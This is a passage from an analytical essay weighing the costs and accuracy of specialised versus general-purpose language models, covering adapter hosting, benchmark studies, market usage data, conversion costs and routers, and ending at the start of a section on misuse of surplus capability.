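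The host could add AB into W permanently, which adds no arithmetic when the model runs. But as *CaraServe* (2024) points out, the base model can be merged with only one adapter at a time, so a host with 25 customers needs 25 copies of it. For a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, that is 350 gigabytes instead of 14, and customers on different copies can't share a batch. If the host instead computes xAB separately for each request, it can batch all the customers' requests for xW, which is the larger computation.

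This works on modest hardware. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7b, a small open model, to thousands of users from a single A100, the predecessor of the H100. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine. *Scute* (2026) describes a system that served 1,024 customers from one RTX A6000, a workstation card, using even smaller kinds of adapter, of a few megabytes each. It handled one and a half times as many requests within its time limits with these adapters as with the same adapters converted to LoRA form.

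A rarely used adapter costs the host little more than storage, and *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that some adapters in production are much more popular than others. Its method, which places adapters according to their size and demand, needed up to 50% fewer processors to meet the same response times. This is good evidence for Belcak and colleagues' claim about scheduling, at least for companies that host many variants.

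According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), businesses already run thousands of specialised models as adapters on a shared base model. The paper also warns of privacy and security risks when hosts reuse stored results from one customer's conversation in another's. Not every developer offers this kind of shared hosting. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, though existing fine-tuned models will keep running until the company retires their base models.

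Shared hosting therefore removes much of the running-cost argument against specialised models, but it does so by running each of them on top of a general model. If the shop rents an adapter trained on questions about parcels, every request still passes through all the general model's weights. The adapter may make the assistant better at its job, but the host has a financial reason to keep the base model broad enough for all its other customers.

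### Phones and laptops

Models on phones and laptops also avoid the cost of an idle server, because the customer has already bought the processor. For the deployer, H is close to zero, and so is the price per token. But the device has only one user. *Minions* (2025) notes that it can't count on enough simultaneous requests to fill a batch, and that most models need a batch of more than 100 before calculating takes longer than reading the weights. The device therefore reads the whole model for every token, as in the first row of the batching table.

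With a batch size of one, a model with a tenth as many weights runs about ten times as fast on the same device and takes up a tenth of the memory. These are good reasons to choose a small model, but a small model can still be general. If several applications on a phone need a language model, sharing one general model takes up less memory than having a separate model for each.

### Breadth and depth

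Sharing a model between customers is a good explanation for why it can do more kinds of work than any one of them needs. A host fills its batches most easily when the model can take requests of every kind. It can then process one customer's invoices at night, using capacity that another customer's shoppers leave idle. If the model could answer only questions about parcels, the host would have to fill its batches with requests from shops. Similar reasons favour a general base model for shared adapters and for models on phones.

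Sharing explains surplus depth less well. It does make very large models available to small customers. In Erdil's efficient arrangement, GPT-4 runs on 100 H100s, which would cost about $290,000 a month at Runpod's price, far more than a shop could pay for its own copy. But small general models have the same advantage, since OpenAI also spreads the cost of Luna's hardware over many customers. The shop would pay $18 a month for the same 100 million tokens on Luna and $1,800 on Astra. If it chooses Astra, it must expect better answers or some other benefit worth the extra $1,782.

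## Do specialised models do their own task better?

The shop would have a good reason to rent a large general-purpose model if the model gave better answers than a small specialised one. Researchers have compared the two kinds many times, and each has done better on some tasks.

The argument for specialised models is that a model has a limited number of weights, and one that only sorts messages about parcels can use all of them for that task. A general-purpose model must also use its weights to store French grammar and organic chemistry. Training the specialised model on the deployer's examples also teaches it what the deployer counts as a right answer.

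The argument for a general-purpose model is that real requests vary widely. One might be a misspelt complaint in Polish, and a model with wide training was probably trained on something similar to most of them. Comparing a specialised model with a general one of the same size would show the effect of specialisation most clearly. But most published tests compare a small specialised model with a much larger general one, so their results combine the effects of size and specialisation.

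### Specialists in finance and medicine

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion weights. Bloomberg assembled more than 700 billion tokens of training text for it from its own archives and public datasets. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4 and with small models trained for one task each. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper and did not fine-tune GPT-4.

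The scores in this table are out of 100. The last task is scored by accuracy and the others by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the right items and reports few wrong ones.

| Task | Examples in the large models' prompts | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 5 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of finance headlines and posts | 5 | 75 | 88 | 87 |
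| Sorting commodity headlines | 5 | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 20 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Relations between companies, people and other entities | 10 | not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Conversations about company accounts | 0 | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks that both models did. Some of the gaps are unreliable, because the headline test had six categories while Bloomberg's had nine, and Li and colleagues made their own test split for a second task. But these differences could hardly explain the 33-point gap on the conversation task.

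Bloomberg's financial training did help. BloombergGPT beat three older general-purpose models on four of the five tasks, by 22 points in one case, even though one of those models had 176 billion weights. GPT-4 was a much better general-purpose model than those three. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain why it beat BloombergGPT.

The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did, with clear wins on the headline, name and relation tasks. BloombergGPT specialised in a subject, while each small model specialised in one task with a fixed form of answer. A bigger general-purpose model also picks up knowledge of a subject from its training text, but it is less likely to pick up one dataset's rules for labelling headlines.

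Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general-purpose model PaLM 2 for medicine. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with Medprompt, a prompting method that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

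For each exam question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in the benchmark's training set. It puts them in the prompt with their correct answers and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most common answer. The explanations added 3.4 points, and the similar examples and the repeated answers added 2.2 points each.

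GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical tests, but Medprompt raised it to first place on eight and a tie on the ninth. Nori and colleagues showed that a deployer can put labelled medical questions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning a model on them, but the deployer still needs the labelled questions. They did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, whose own prompting method used up to 44 model calls per question. All but one of them worked at Microsoft, and the other worked at OpenAI. They warn that exam scores do not show how a model would perform in real medical practice.

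A follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), tested o1-preview, a newer general-purpose model from OpenAI that was trained to reason before it answers. On medical tests like these, o1-preview mostly did better without special prompting than GPT-4 did with Medprompt. Adding examples to o1-preview's prompt made its results worse.

### Small models against large ones

The best-known results in favour of small models come from text classification, in which a model gives each text one label from a fixed list. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) fine-tuned five models with 125 to 435 million weights on four tasks, using roughly 1,000 to 7,800 labelled texts for each task. They compared these models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They gave the large models instructions but no examples, and did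 not fine-tune them. The table gives accuracy.

| Task | Best small model | Best of the three large models | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news, positive or negative | 92% | 87% | 73% |
| Tweets for or against a Supreme Court nominee | 94% | 61% | 50% |
| Anger in German political texts | 89% | 20% | 71% |
| Parties' opposition to the EU, in three grades | 92% | 38% | 83% |

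Three of these four gaps are probably due more to the prompts and labels than to the models. GPT-4's score of 20% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, which suggests a mix-up in the labels or the prompt. In the tweet task, the model had to identify the stance "towards the given text", but the prompt never mentioned the nominee, Brett Kavanaugh. In the last task, it had to rate how strongly a text supports leaving the EU, but the human coders put mere demands for reform in the middle grade. A model can't infer this from the prompt alone, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from the labelled texts.

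The economic news is the fairest of the four tests, and the small model leads by five points there. Even that lead depended on choosing the right one, since one of the five small models scored only 81%. Bucher and Martini also put examples in the prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and saw no improvement, but they mention this only in a footnote about exploratory tests.

Broader studies from the same year mostly agree with them. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) covers 16 datasets and reports that small models fine-tuned on all the training data did considerably better than larger models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, given at most one example in the prompt. The literature review in *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) says fine-tuned small models generally beat larger models given a few examples, but also cites work in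 which the larger models won. All the large models in these tests are now several generations old.

Information extraction, the task of an invoice reader, is harder because the model must fill in a form from a document. In *Extract-0*, Godoy (2025) fine-tuned an open model with 7.66 billion weights on 280,128 examples that a language model had generated from real documents. Generating the data and training the model cost $196 in total. On 1,000 test documents, the fine-tuned model scored 0.573 out of 1, against 0.464 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.457 for GPT-4.1. Godoy reports no fine-tuning of the OpenAI models and doesn't say whether their prompts included examples.

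The test favoured Extract-0 in two ways. In the last stage of training, Godoy rewarded the model for scoring well on the same measure he used in the test. This was not decisive, because the model had already reached 0.507 before that stage. A more serious problem is that the same process generated the test documents and the training data. In all three examples printed in the paper, the instructions specify a single piece of text for a field where the expected answer is a list. Extract-0 could learn this mismatch in training, but o3 would lose marks for following the instructions.

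Extract-0 also casts doubt on the argument about limited weights. The original open model scored 0.232 on the same test, so specialisation more than doubled the score of a model of the same size. But Godoy trained LoRA adapters, which had 0.53% as many weights as the whole model, and left the original weights unchanged. So the improvement came from teaching a general-purpose model what this task requires, not from removing its knowledge of French grammar to make room. This included teaching it to write its answers in a valid format, which it did 43% of the time before training and 89% after.

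Newer general-purpose models did better in *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), which compares ten coding agents (which write and run programs as they work) with eight configurations of commercial extraction services. The two best agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, beat all the specialised services on both individual values and the share of documents extracted without error. No system extracted more than 61% of documents without error.

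The agents cost more per page, and one service, LlamaExtract, performed nearly as well as the best agent for less money. The benchmark also uses deliberately difficult documents, which favours more capable models, so ordinary invoices might not show the same gap. The services may not be specialised models, since a company can build an extraction service on a general-purpose model.

None of these studies compared a small fine-tuned model with a fine-tuned version of the best general-purpose model at the time, so they can't separate the benefit of being small and specialised from the benefit of training on the task. Med-PaLM 2 is the closest to a fine-tuned large model, and it beat GPT-4 until GPT-4 was also given labelled examples.

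### When specialisation pays

A specialised model does best when its inputs resemble its training examples. The small model that found names in financial agreements scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but the same kind of model scored 17 after training on general text. That was less than half of what GPT-4 scored without any examples.

Specialised models also do better when the set of possible answers is small and fixed. The small models beat GPT-4 at choosing among headline categories or 22 types of relation, but lost to it on questions about company accounts, where the model must work out which calculations to do. On another set of such questions, GPT-4 scored 78% when it wrote out its reasoning, and a fine-tuned model called FinQANet scored 69%. On questions that needed more than two calculations, FinQANet scored 23%, while ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4, scored 32%.

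The deployer also needs enough labelled examples. For classification, a few hundred can be enough. Bucher and Martini found that most of the benefit came from the first 200 to 500. Anyone who uses a general-purpose model needs some labelled examples too, to check that it works.

Finally, the deployer needs enough requests to recover the cost of building the model. Let F be the cost of labelling, training and testing, and N the number of requests. Let e be a model's error rate, L the cost of a mistake and c the running cost per request, with g for the general-purpose model and s for the specialised one. The specialised model pays for itself if:

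N × [(e_g − e_s) × L + (c_g − c_s)] > F

Suppose a general-purpose model gets 13% of requests wrong and a specialised one gets 8% wrong, as in the test on economic news, and both cost the same to run. If a mistake costs ten cents and the specialised model costs $10,000 to build (both invented figures), the specialised model saves half a cent per request and pays for itself after two million requests.

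Our shop could meet all these conditions for labelling each message as a late parcel, a return or a refund. It would have more trouble meeting them for writing replies, because there is no fixed list of right answers. The invoice reader falls in between, because the fields it fills in stay the same but a new supplier may use a layout it has never seen.

### The rare request

A specialised model can make fewer mistakes overall and still be the worse purchase. Suppose 3% of the shop's requests are unlike any of the training examples. The success rates in this table are invented, and it covers 10,000 requests.

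| | Specialised model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 9,700 ordinary requests | 98% | 95% |
| Success rate on 300 unusual requests | 20% | 90% |
| Mistakes on ordinary requests | 194 | 485 |
| Mistakes on unusual requests | 240 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 434 | 515 |
| Overall success rate | 95.7% | 94.9% |

The specialised model makes 291 fewer mistakes than the general-purpose model on ordinary requests but 210 more on unusual ones, which is 81 fewer in total. The general-purpose model is the better choice if a mistake on an unusual request does more than 291/210, or about 1.4, times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one.

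That is a low threshold. An employee can correct an ordinary mistake, such as labelling a return as a refund, in a minute. An unusual request might come from a customer whose new battery charger has caught fire. A classifier with three labels has to choose one, and might file the message under returns.

The usual way of testing models hides this problem. Researchers normally set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest, as Godoy did and as Bucher and Martini did. The test contains the same kinds of request as the training examples, so it measures something like the 98% in the table and gives almost no information about the 20%. To measure the 20%, the shop would have to collect unusual requests separately, and by definition it has few of them.

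The shop could use both models and send only the unusual requests to the general-purpose one. If it recognised every unusual request, the two models together would make 224 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone. If it recognised half of them, they would make 329. But the general-purpose model would still be part of the product, so an attacker could reach its surplus capability by sending an unusual request.

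### Why a lead can expire

BloombergGPT did better than older general-purpose models, but not better than GPT-4. Specialised computer chips have a longer history of the same problem, which Thompson and Spanuth (2018) describe with a simple model in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. Dullien attributed the success of general-purpose processors to their low price. Thompson and Spanuth add that general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialised chip soon fell behind.

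Their model gives a buyer a choice between one specialised chip and, for the same money, a series of general chips over T years. The specialised chip has constant performance P_s. The general chips start at a lower performance, P_u, and improve at a rate of λ a year. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more computing over the whole period, which means that:

P_s / P_u ≥ [(1 + λ)^T − 1] / [T × ln(1 + λ)]

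The period T is longer if the specialised chip is expensive compared with a general one, and its price depends on how many buyers share the design cost. If each general chip lasts m years, designing the specialised chip costs D, making one chip of either kind costs k, and the manufacturer makes n specialised chips, then:

T = (m/2) × [1 + D/(k × n)]

Thompson and Spanuth set m at four years, D at $30 million and k at $50. They compare 2000 to 2004, when general chips' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year, with 2008 to 2013, when it improved by 8% a year. The table shows how many specialised chips a manufacturer would have to make before specialisation paid.

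| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

With a tenfold advantage, which they consider realistic, the slowdown cut the necessary volume by more than 80%. The exact figures for small volumes are hard to take literally, because the formula for T gives 46 years for 27,000 chips, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it fits what happened to electric motors. In the 1910s Hamilton-Beach sold a universal home motor that could drive several appliances. But motors improved too slowly for one cheap design to suit both a fan and a blender, so manufacturers now build a different motor into each.

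The same reasoning applies to language models, with error rates in place of speed. Suppose the specialised model's error rate stays at 8%, while the general-purpose model's starts at 13% and falls by a fraction d each year. The specialised model's lead lasts ln(13/8) / −ln(1 − d) years, which is 1.4 years if d is 30% and 4.6 years if d is 10%.

Take the same costs as before, $10,000 to build the specialised model and ten cents per mistake. The shop has to recover the $10,000 while the lead lasts, and the lead shrinks all the time. With d at 30%, it would need about 3.2 million requests a year. With d at 10%, about 940,000 would be enough. As with chips, a specialised model needs far more volume to pay for itself when general-purpose models are improving quickly. (This leaves out running costs, and the shop might keep a cheaper model after its lead in accuracy had gone.)

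The analogy with chips has limits, because chips can keep getting faster while a model's accuracy can't exceed 100%. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 and a small fine-tuned model both reached 97% accuracy in classifying the sentiment of news sentences on which human annotators had all agreed. Better general-purpose models can add almost nothing on a task like that, so the choice depends on price and convenience.

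A specialised model is also much cheaper to replace than a specialised chip. Godoy's training runs cost $154 in computing, excluding the cost of the generated data, while a new chip design costs $30 million. When a better small model comes out, the shop could fine-tune that model on its existing labelled messages and regain some of its lead. It would have to repeat this work for each replacement, and test each new model before using it with customers.

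## Why do firms rarely replace the general model?

A firm could keep its specialised model ahead of general models by fine-tuning a replacement every year or so. Few firms seem to do this, although the evidence is indirect. Models that companies run on their own servers don't appear in anyone else's sales records, so researchers mostly count the use of rented models. Firms that rent usually settle on a single model.

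### One model for most of the work

Demirer and colleagues studied daily records of firms that rented models through Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model. The share that used several grew from about 25% to almost 50% over the two years, but at most of those firms a single model still accounted for more than 90% of use. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out alternatives, not assigning a different model to each task. At a sizeable minority, however, a second model accounted for at least 15% of use.

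Azure's records cover only the models a firm uses on Azure. OpenAI made almost all the widely used models on the service at the time, so a firm that also rented Claude from Amazon, or ran a fine-tuned model on its own servers, would still count as using one model. Many of the firms may also have had only one product to run.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a finance paper that relates share prices to the use of language models, gives more recent figures. It covers 380 trillion tokens that customers bought through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. The median account sent 93% of its tokens to its most-used model, and the average was 79%. About 40% of accounts used only one model, and the average among the rest was about 66%. Usage was much less concentrated than on Azure, perhaps because OpenRouter attracts customers who want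 to switch models.

The median account was active on only three days, which gave its user little time to need a second model. But Borri and colleagues count every version as a separate model, so a customer who moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 counts as using two.

Individual applications can look much more varied in the models they use. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that four popular applications on OpenRouter each ran on a mix of models. Cline and Roo Code, two programming assistants, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most but also made heavy use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others. Some of this variety may come from individual programmers choosing their favourites rather than from the companies behind the applications matching models to tasks.

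### Weaker models that are still general

A firm that uses one model doesn't necessarily use the strongest. Demirer and colleagues compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines results from eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The usage figures are from OpenRouter in late 2025.

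| Model or group of users | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model available in December 2025 | above 0.7 |
| 90th percentile of all tokens | about 0.6 |
| Programming, average | 0.51 |
| Science, average | 0.47 |
| Median of all tokens | 0.44 |
| Trivia, average | 0.37 |
| Translation, average | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, the best model in 2023 | 0.24 |

At least nine-tenths of tokens therefore went to models well below the best one. Users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). This is strong evidence that many buyers don't pay for ability they can't use. Some important work also goes to cheap models, as legal users paid only $0.16.

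But the buyers who chose weaker models reduced surplus depth far more than surplus breadth. The average model people used for translation scored higher than GPT-4, which could already write programs and do well on medical exam questions.

The evidence on model size is less certain. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion weights lost share to larger ones over the year to November 2025, even though developers kept releasing new small models. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that companies often run small models themselves and OpenRouter's data doesn't cover that use, so total use of small models may have grown. This gap matters a great deal here, because a firm replacing a rented general model would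 often use a small model on its own server.

Specialised models do attract users when there is enough demand for their subject. Models with 15 to 70 billion weights had almost no share of OpenRouter's traffic until November 2024, when Qwen released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a programming model. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast programming model, which won a very large share within a week. Demirer and colleagues attribute its success to partnerships with coding applications and subsidised prices; it was free on Roo Code. Programming accounted for about half of OpenRouter's tokens by then, which gives developers a much stronger reason to make a model for it than for questions about parcels.

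### What buyers did with falling prices

Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability and found that the price of GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and moving between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers could have kept the same level of ability and paid far less. Instead, the median score of the tokens they bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

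Some of this increase is probably surplus depth, since questions about parcels don't get harder when a shop moves its assistant to a new version. The increase also partly reflects harder work, because programmers tend to need strong models and programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The 11% figure is less reliable than the later one because OpenRouter only began labeling requests consistently in May.

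Developers' pricing also steers customers towards more capable models. In a typical week, hosts changed the prices of 5.5% of the open models they offered, but only 1.8% of the closed ones. A closed developer usually leaves an old model's price alone and releases a better version at about the same price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A customer's easiest option is to change the model name in its software and keep paying about the same. To save money, it has to find and test a cheaper model.

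Customers are slow to look for savings even when they could keep the same model. Many companies host the same open models at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% processes about 11% more tokens. One would expect a much bigger increase if customers readily switched between sellers of the same product. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some customers, so this preliminary estimate reflects more than how much customers care about price.

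### Replacing one general model with another

Firms do replace models, and can do so quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, up from about 30% in September. None of them had been released in February 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, customers' use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as their use of the new model rose. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Fradkin found that use of three models released in early 2025 jumped at first, then levelled off within a few weeks.

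Users don't all switch to a new model at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept many users after its successor came out, and people who used models for marketing and trivia adopted new versions more slowly than programmers and lawyers did.

Switching between general models from the same supplier is easy because the new model does everything the old one did. The firm can usually keep its prompts, with some testing and adjustment, and its connection to the supplier. Replacing a general model with a specialised one is harder.

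### What a conversion involves

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* sets out a six-step procedure for moving an agent's work from a large general model to small specialised ones. The paper doesn't estimate how long the steps take, so the staff time in this table is invented.

| Step | What the staff have to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log calls | Record the prompts, answers and tool use, with encryption and limits on who can read them | 2 weeks |
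| 2. Clean the data | Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal and confidential details | 3 weeks |
| 3. Cluster tasks | Group similar requests with software and decide which groups deserve a model | 1 week |
| 4. Pick a small model | Compare candidates' abilities, licences and memory needs | 1 week |
| 5. Fine-tune | Prepare a dataset for each task, train the model and test it | 3 weeks |
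| 6. Repeat | Retrain as requests change or better small models appear | more weeks each time |

Computing is a very small part of the cost of replacing a general model. Belcak and colleagues say that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours of processor time. But the first ten weeks of an engineer's work cost about $34,600, assuming $15,000 a month as in the earlier example of a dedicated server.

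The next table shows how long our shop would take to recover that money, based on its monthly bill for 100 million tokens and the generous assumption that the specialised model costs nothing to run.

| Rented model that the shop replaces | Monthly bill | Time to recover $34,600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,800 | 19 months |
| GPT-6 Sol | $360 | 8 years |
| GPT-6 Luna | $18 | 160 years |

A shop that wants to spend less than it does on Astra can try Luna, which is much easier than building a specialised model. If Luna's answers are good enough, the shop saves 99% of its bill after a few days of testing. The main alternative to a specialised model is therefore a cheap general one, and once the shop has switched to that, specialising could save it at most another $18 a month. A company with a thousand times the shop's traffic would pay Luna's developer $18,000 a month, so it could recover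 the cost of ten weeks of staff time fairly quickly if its own servers were cheap enough.

The procedure also leaves out much of what the shop's assistant does. In step 1, Belcak and colleagues tell the company to log only the calls that aren't part of a conversation with a person. An agent makes many such calls, for example to fill in the details of a database search. The shop could convert the step that labels incoming messages, but the procedure doesn't cover writing replies to customers, so the shop would probably still rent a general model for that.

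Replacing the general model takes longer for rare tasks because firms need more time to collect enough examples. Suppose the shop's 100 million tokens make up 100,000 requests a month, and 1% of them are about customs charges. The shop would need ten months to log 10,000 examples. A simple labelling task may need only a few hundred, so the shop could start sooner on one of those.

Cleaning the data takes care as well as time. Belcak and colleagues point out that automated tools can find and mask many kinds of personal data, and that software can paraphrase confidential documents. Somebody still has to check the results, because a model may later output a customer's address left in its training data. If the company trains the small model to copy the large model's answers, somebody should also check those answers for mistakes, or the small model will learn them.

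A general model reduces most of this work to writing and testing a prompt. Later changes are easier too. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, an employee edits one line of the prompt. A model fine-tuned on thousands of old replies may keep giving the 30-day period in its replies, and the shop may have to correct the examples and retrain it.

### The value of keeping options open

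The general model also saves work when a firm has several products. If the shop used one model for its customer assistant, its invoice reader and its product descriptions, it would have one contract to negotiate, one bill to check and one supplier whose security and data handling its staff must review. Each product would still need its own tests. If the shop chose a specialised model from a different company for each product, it would have three contracts and three reviews. The staff could avoid some of that work by fine-tuning three small models themselves, but then they would have to maintain all three.

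A firm may also not know what its product will have to do next year. The shop might start selling in Poland, or ask customers to send photographs of damaged goods. A suitable general model could handle the new work with a longer prompt, while a specialised one might need new data and more training. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

A simple calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Let K be the cost of building the specialised model, T the number of years it would otherwise last, and S the yearly saving from using it. Let q be the chance in any year that the product changes so much that the firm must build the model again. The specialised model is worth building if:

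S > K/T + qK

If the shop replaces Astra, S is at most $21,600. With K at $34,600 and T at three years, the model is worth building only if q is below about 29%. A shop that expects a big change every three years or so would lose money on it. (The formula ignores interest and assumes that rebuilding costs as much as building.)

Firms also gain by waiting because general models keep improving. The best score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 0.24 for GPT-4 to above 0.7 by the end of 2025, and customers could often get the improvement without paying more per token. A firm that switches to a new version has to check that its old prompts still work, but it doesn't have to collect data or train anything.

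The developer can also force a change by retiring an old model. Demirer and colleagues note that some models on OpenRouter have disappeared, although fewer than one might expect. A company with its own copy of a model's weights can run it for as long as it likes, but a firm that rents a model can lose access to it, even if it is a fine-tuned model rented from OpenAI. If the firm has only written a prompt, its quickest response is to move to the developer's next general model.

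### The barriers that supporters of small models name

Belcak and colleagues, who consider small models suitable for agents, name three barriers that keep new agents using large general models. They regard these barriers as practical difficulties rather than flaws in small models.

The first barrier they identify is the money companies have already invested in large data centres for general models, which they put at $57 billion. They argue that the industry built its tools around this way of working and neglected the alternatives. That explanation was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the newcomers hosted open models. A firm that wants to rent a small open model now has plenty of choice, but less if it needs one already trained for its task. By December 2025, OpenRouter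 had listed only 434 open models, while Hugging Face, a website where people share models, had hundreds of thousands.

The second barrier is that developers design and test small models with the same general benchmarks as large ones. Belcak and colleagues say that small models easily beat larger ones on tests of what agents need, but their source is a paper about Hymba, one of Nvidia's own small models. Their point about benchmarks is still convincing, because a developer that wants a good score on tests of mathematics, science and programming has to train its small model in all three. General benchmarks therefore help explain why small models have so many abilities that a narrow task doesn't need.

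The last barrier they list is that small models get less marketing and press attention. This may matter for a shop owner who has heard only of ChatGPT. But it can't explain much on OpenRouter, where customers see hundreds of models side by side and small open models still lost share.

The paper's three barriers don't include staff time. Belcak and colleagues discuss it elsewhere as part of the cost of running servers, but they call conversion itself "painless". For a firm the size of our shop, the ten weeks of work are probably a bigger obstacle than any of the three.

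### How many calls could a small model take over?

Belcak and colleagues also estimate what share of the model calls in three open-source agents specialised small models could handle. They put it at about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with separate roles for a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a tester. Those calls are mostly for routine code and documents that follow a template. The estimate is 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows. It is 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and clicking, because many of its click sequences repeat.

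The three estimates are judgements Belcak and colleagues made from reading about what each agent does, not measurements of the agents running on small models. All three leave the hardest work, such as designing a program or dealing with an unexpected error, to a large model.

The share of calls that small models can handle can overstate the saving. Suppose MetaGPT makes 100 calls and 60 of them move to small models that cost a tenth as much per token. If every call uses the same number of tokens, the bill falls by 54%. But the 40 difficult calls left on the large model probably involve longer prompts and more reasoning. If each uses five times as many tokens as an easy call, the bill falls by only 21%. The firm would also have to maintain the small models while still paying for the large one.

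### Routers as a partial alternative

A router gets some of the savings without any specialised model, by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to the expensive general model. The simplest kind follows rules, such as sending every question from the "track parcel" page to the cheap model. Another kind uses a small classifier to predict whether the cheap model will answer a request well. In a third design, called a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the software passes the request to the expensive model if the answer fails a check.

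Suppose a router for our shop sends 80% of tokens to Luna, at an average of $0.18 per million, and 20% to Astra, at $18. The average price is:

0.8 × $0.18 + 0.2 × $18 = $3.74 per million tokens

The shop's monthly bill falls from $1,800 to $374, a saving of 79%. If the router is set more cautiously and sends 40% to Astra, the saving is 59%. A cascade costs slightly more than a router that decides in advance, because Luna processes every request, but at these prices the difference is four cents per million tokens. These savings exclude the cost of the router and of any mistakes it makes. A router that misclassifies a hard request as easy may give the customer a bad answer, and a cascade can do the same if its check accepts a confident but wrong answer.

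Market data give some idea of how common such arrangements are. On Azure, a sizeable minority of the firms that used several models sent at least 15% of their use to a second model, as a firm with an 80/20 split would. On OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues found that accounts used two or more models on 32% of their active days. Routers can explain only part of this multi-model use, because people also try out models and choose them by hand.

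OpenRouter does a good deal of routing, but much of it is between companies that host the same model. According to Demirer and colleagues, the service can choose a host by price, speed or response time, and developers can name a second model to use if the first is unavailable. Routing between hosts probably explains why more accounts in Borri and colleagues' data used two or more providers (70%) than used two or more models (60%). Changing the host can save money, but the customer still gets the same model, with its surplus capability.

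Agents seem to be routing more work between models. Requests in which a model called an outside tool rose from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026, while their price per token fell. Borri and colleagues think firms were sending more of this work to cheaper models to control spending. They also point to caching, in which a host stores the repeated parts of a prompt and charges much less to reread them. They don't separate the two effects, so the fall in price doesn't measure how much routing saves.

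A router also weakens the case for a specialised model. In the example with an 80/20 split, Astra accounts for $360 of the shop's $374 bill and Luna for the other $14. Even a specialised model that answered all the easy requests for free would cut the bill by only 4%. To save much more, the shop would have to send fewer requests to Astra, but Astra handles the varied and difficult requests, which suit a specialised model least.

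## How does unneeded capability help attackers and misusers?

A shop that keeps a general model also keeps the model's ability to write programs, discuss chemistry and talk about sex, even if it puts a router in front of it. Customers can use those abilities for purposes the shop never intended, and outsiders can try to use them against the shop or its customers. Both have happened to real products, but some of the best-known stories are probably hoaxes, and others describe mistakes that a much narrower system could have made.

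### Free programming help from a shop assistant

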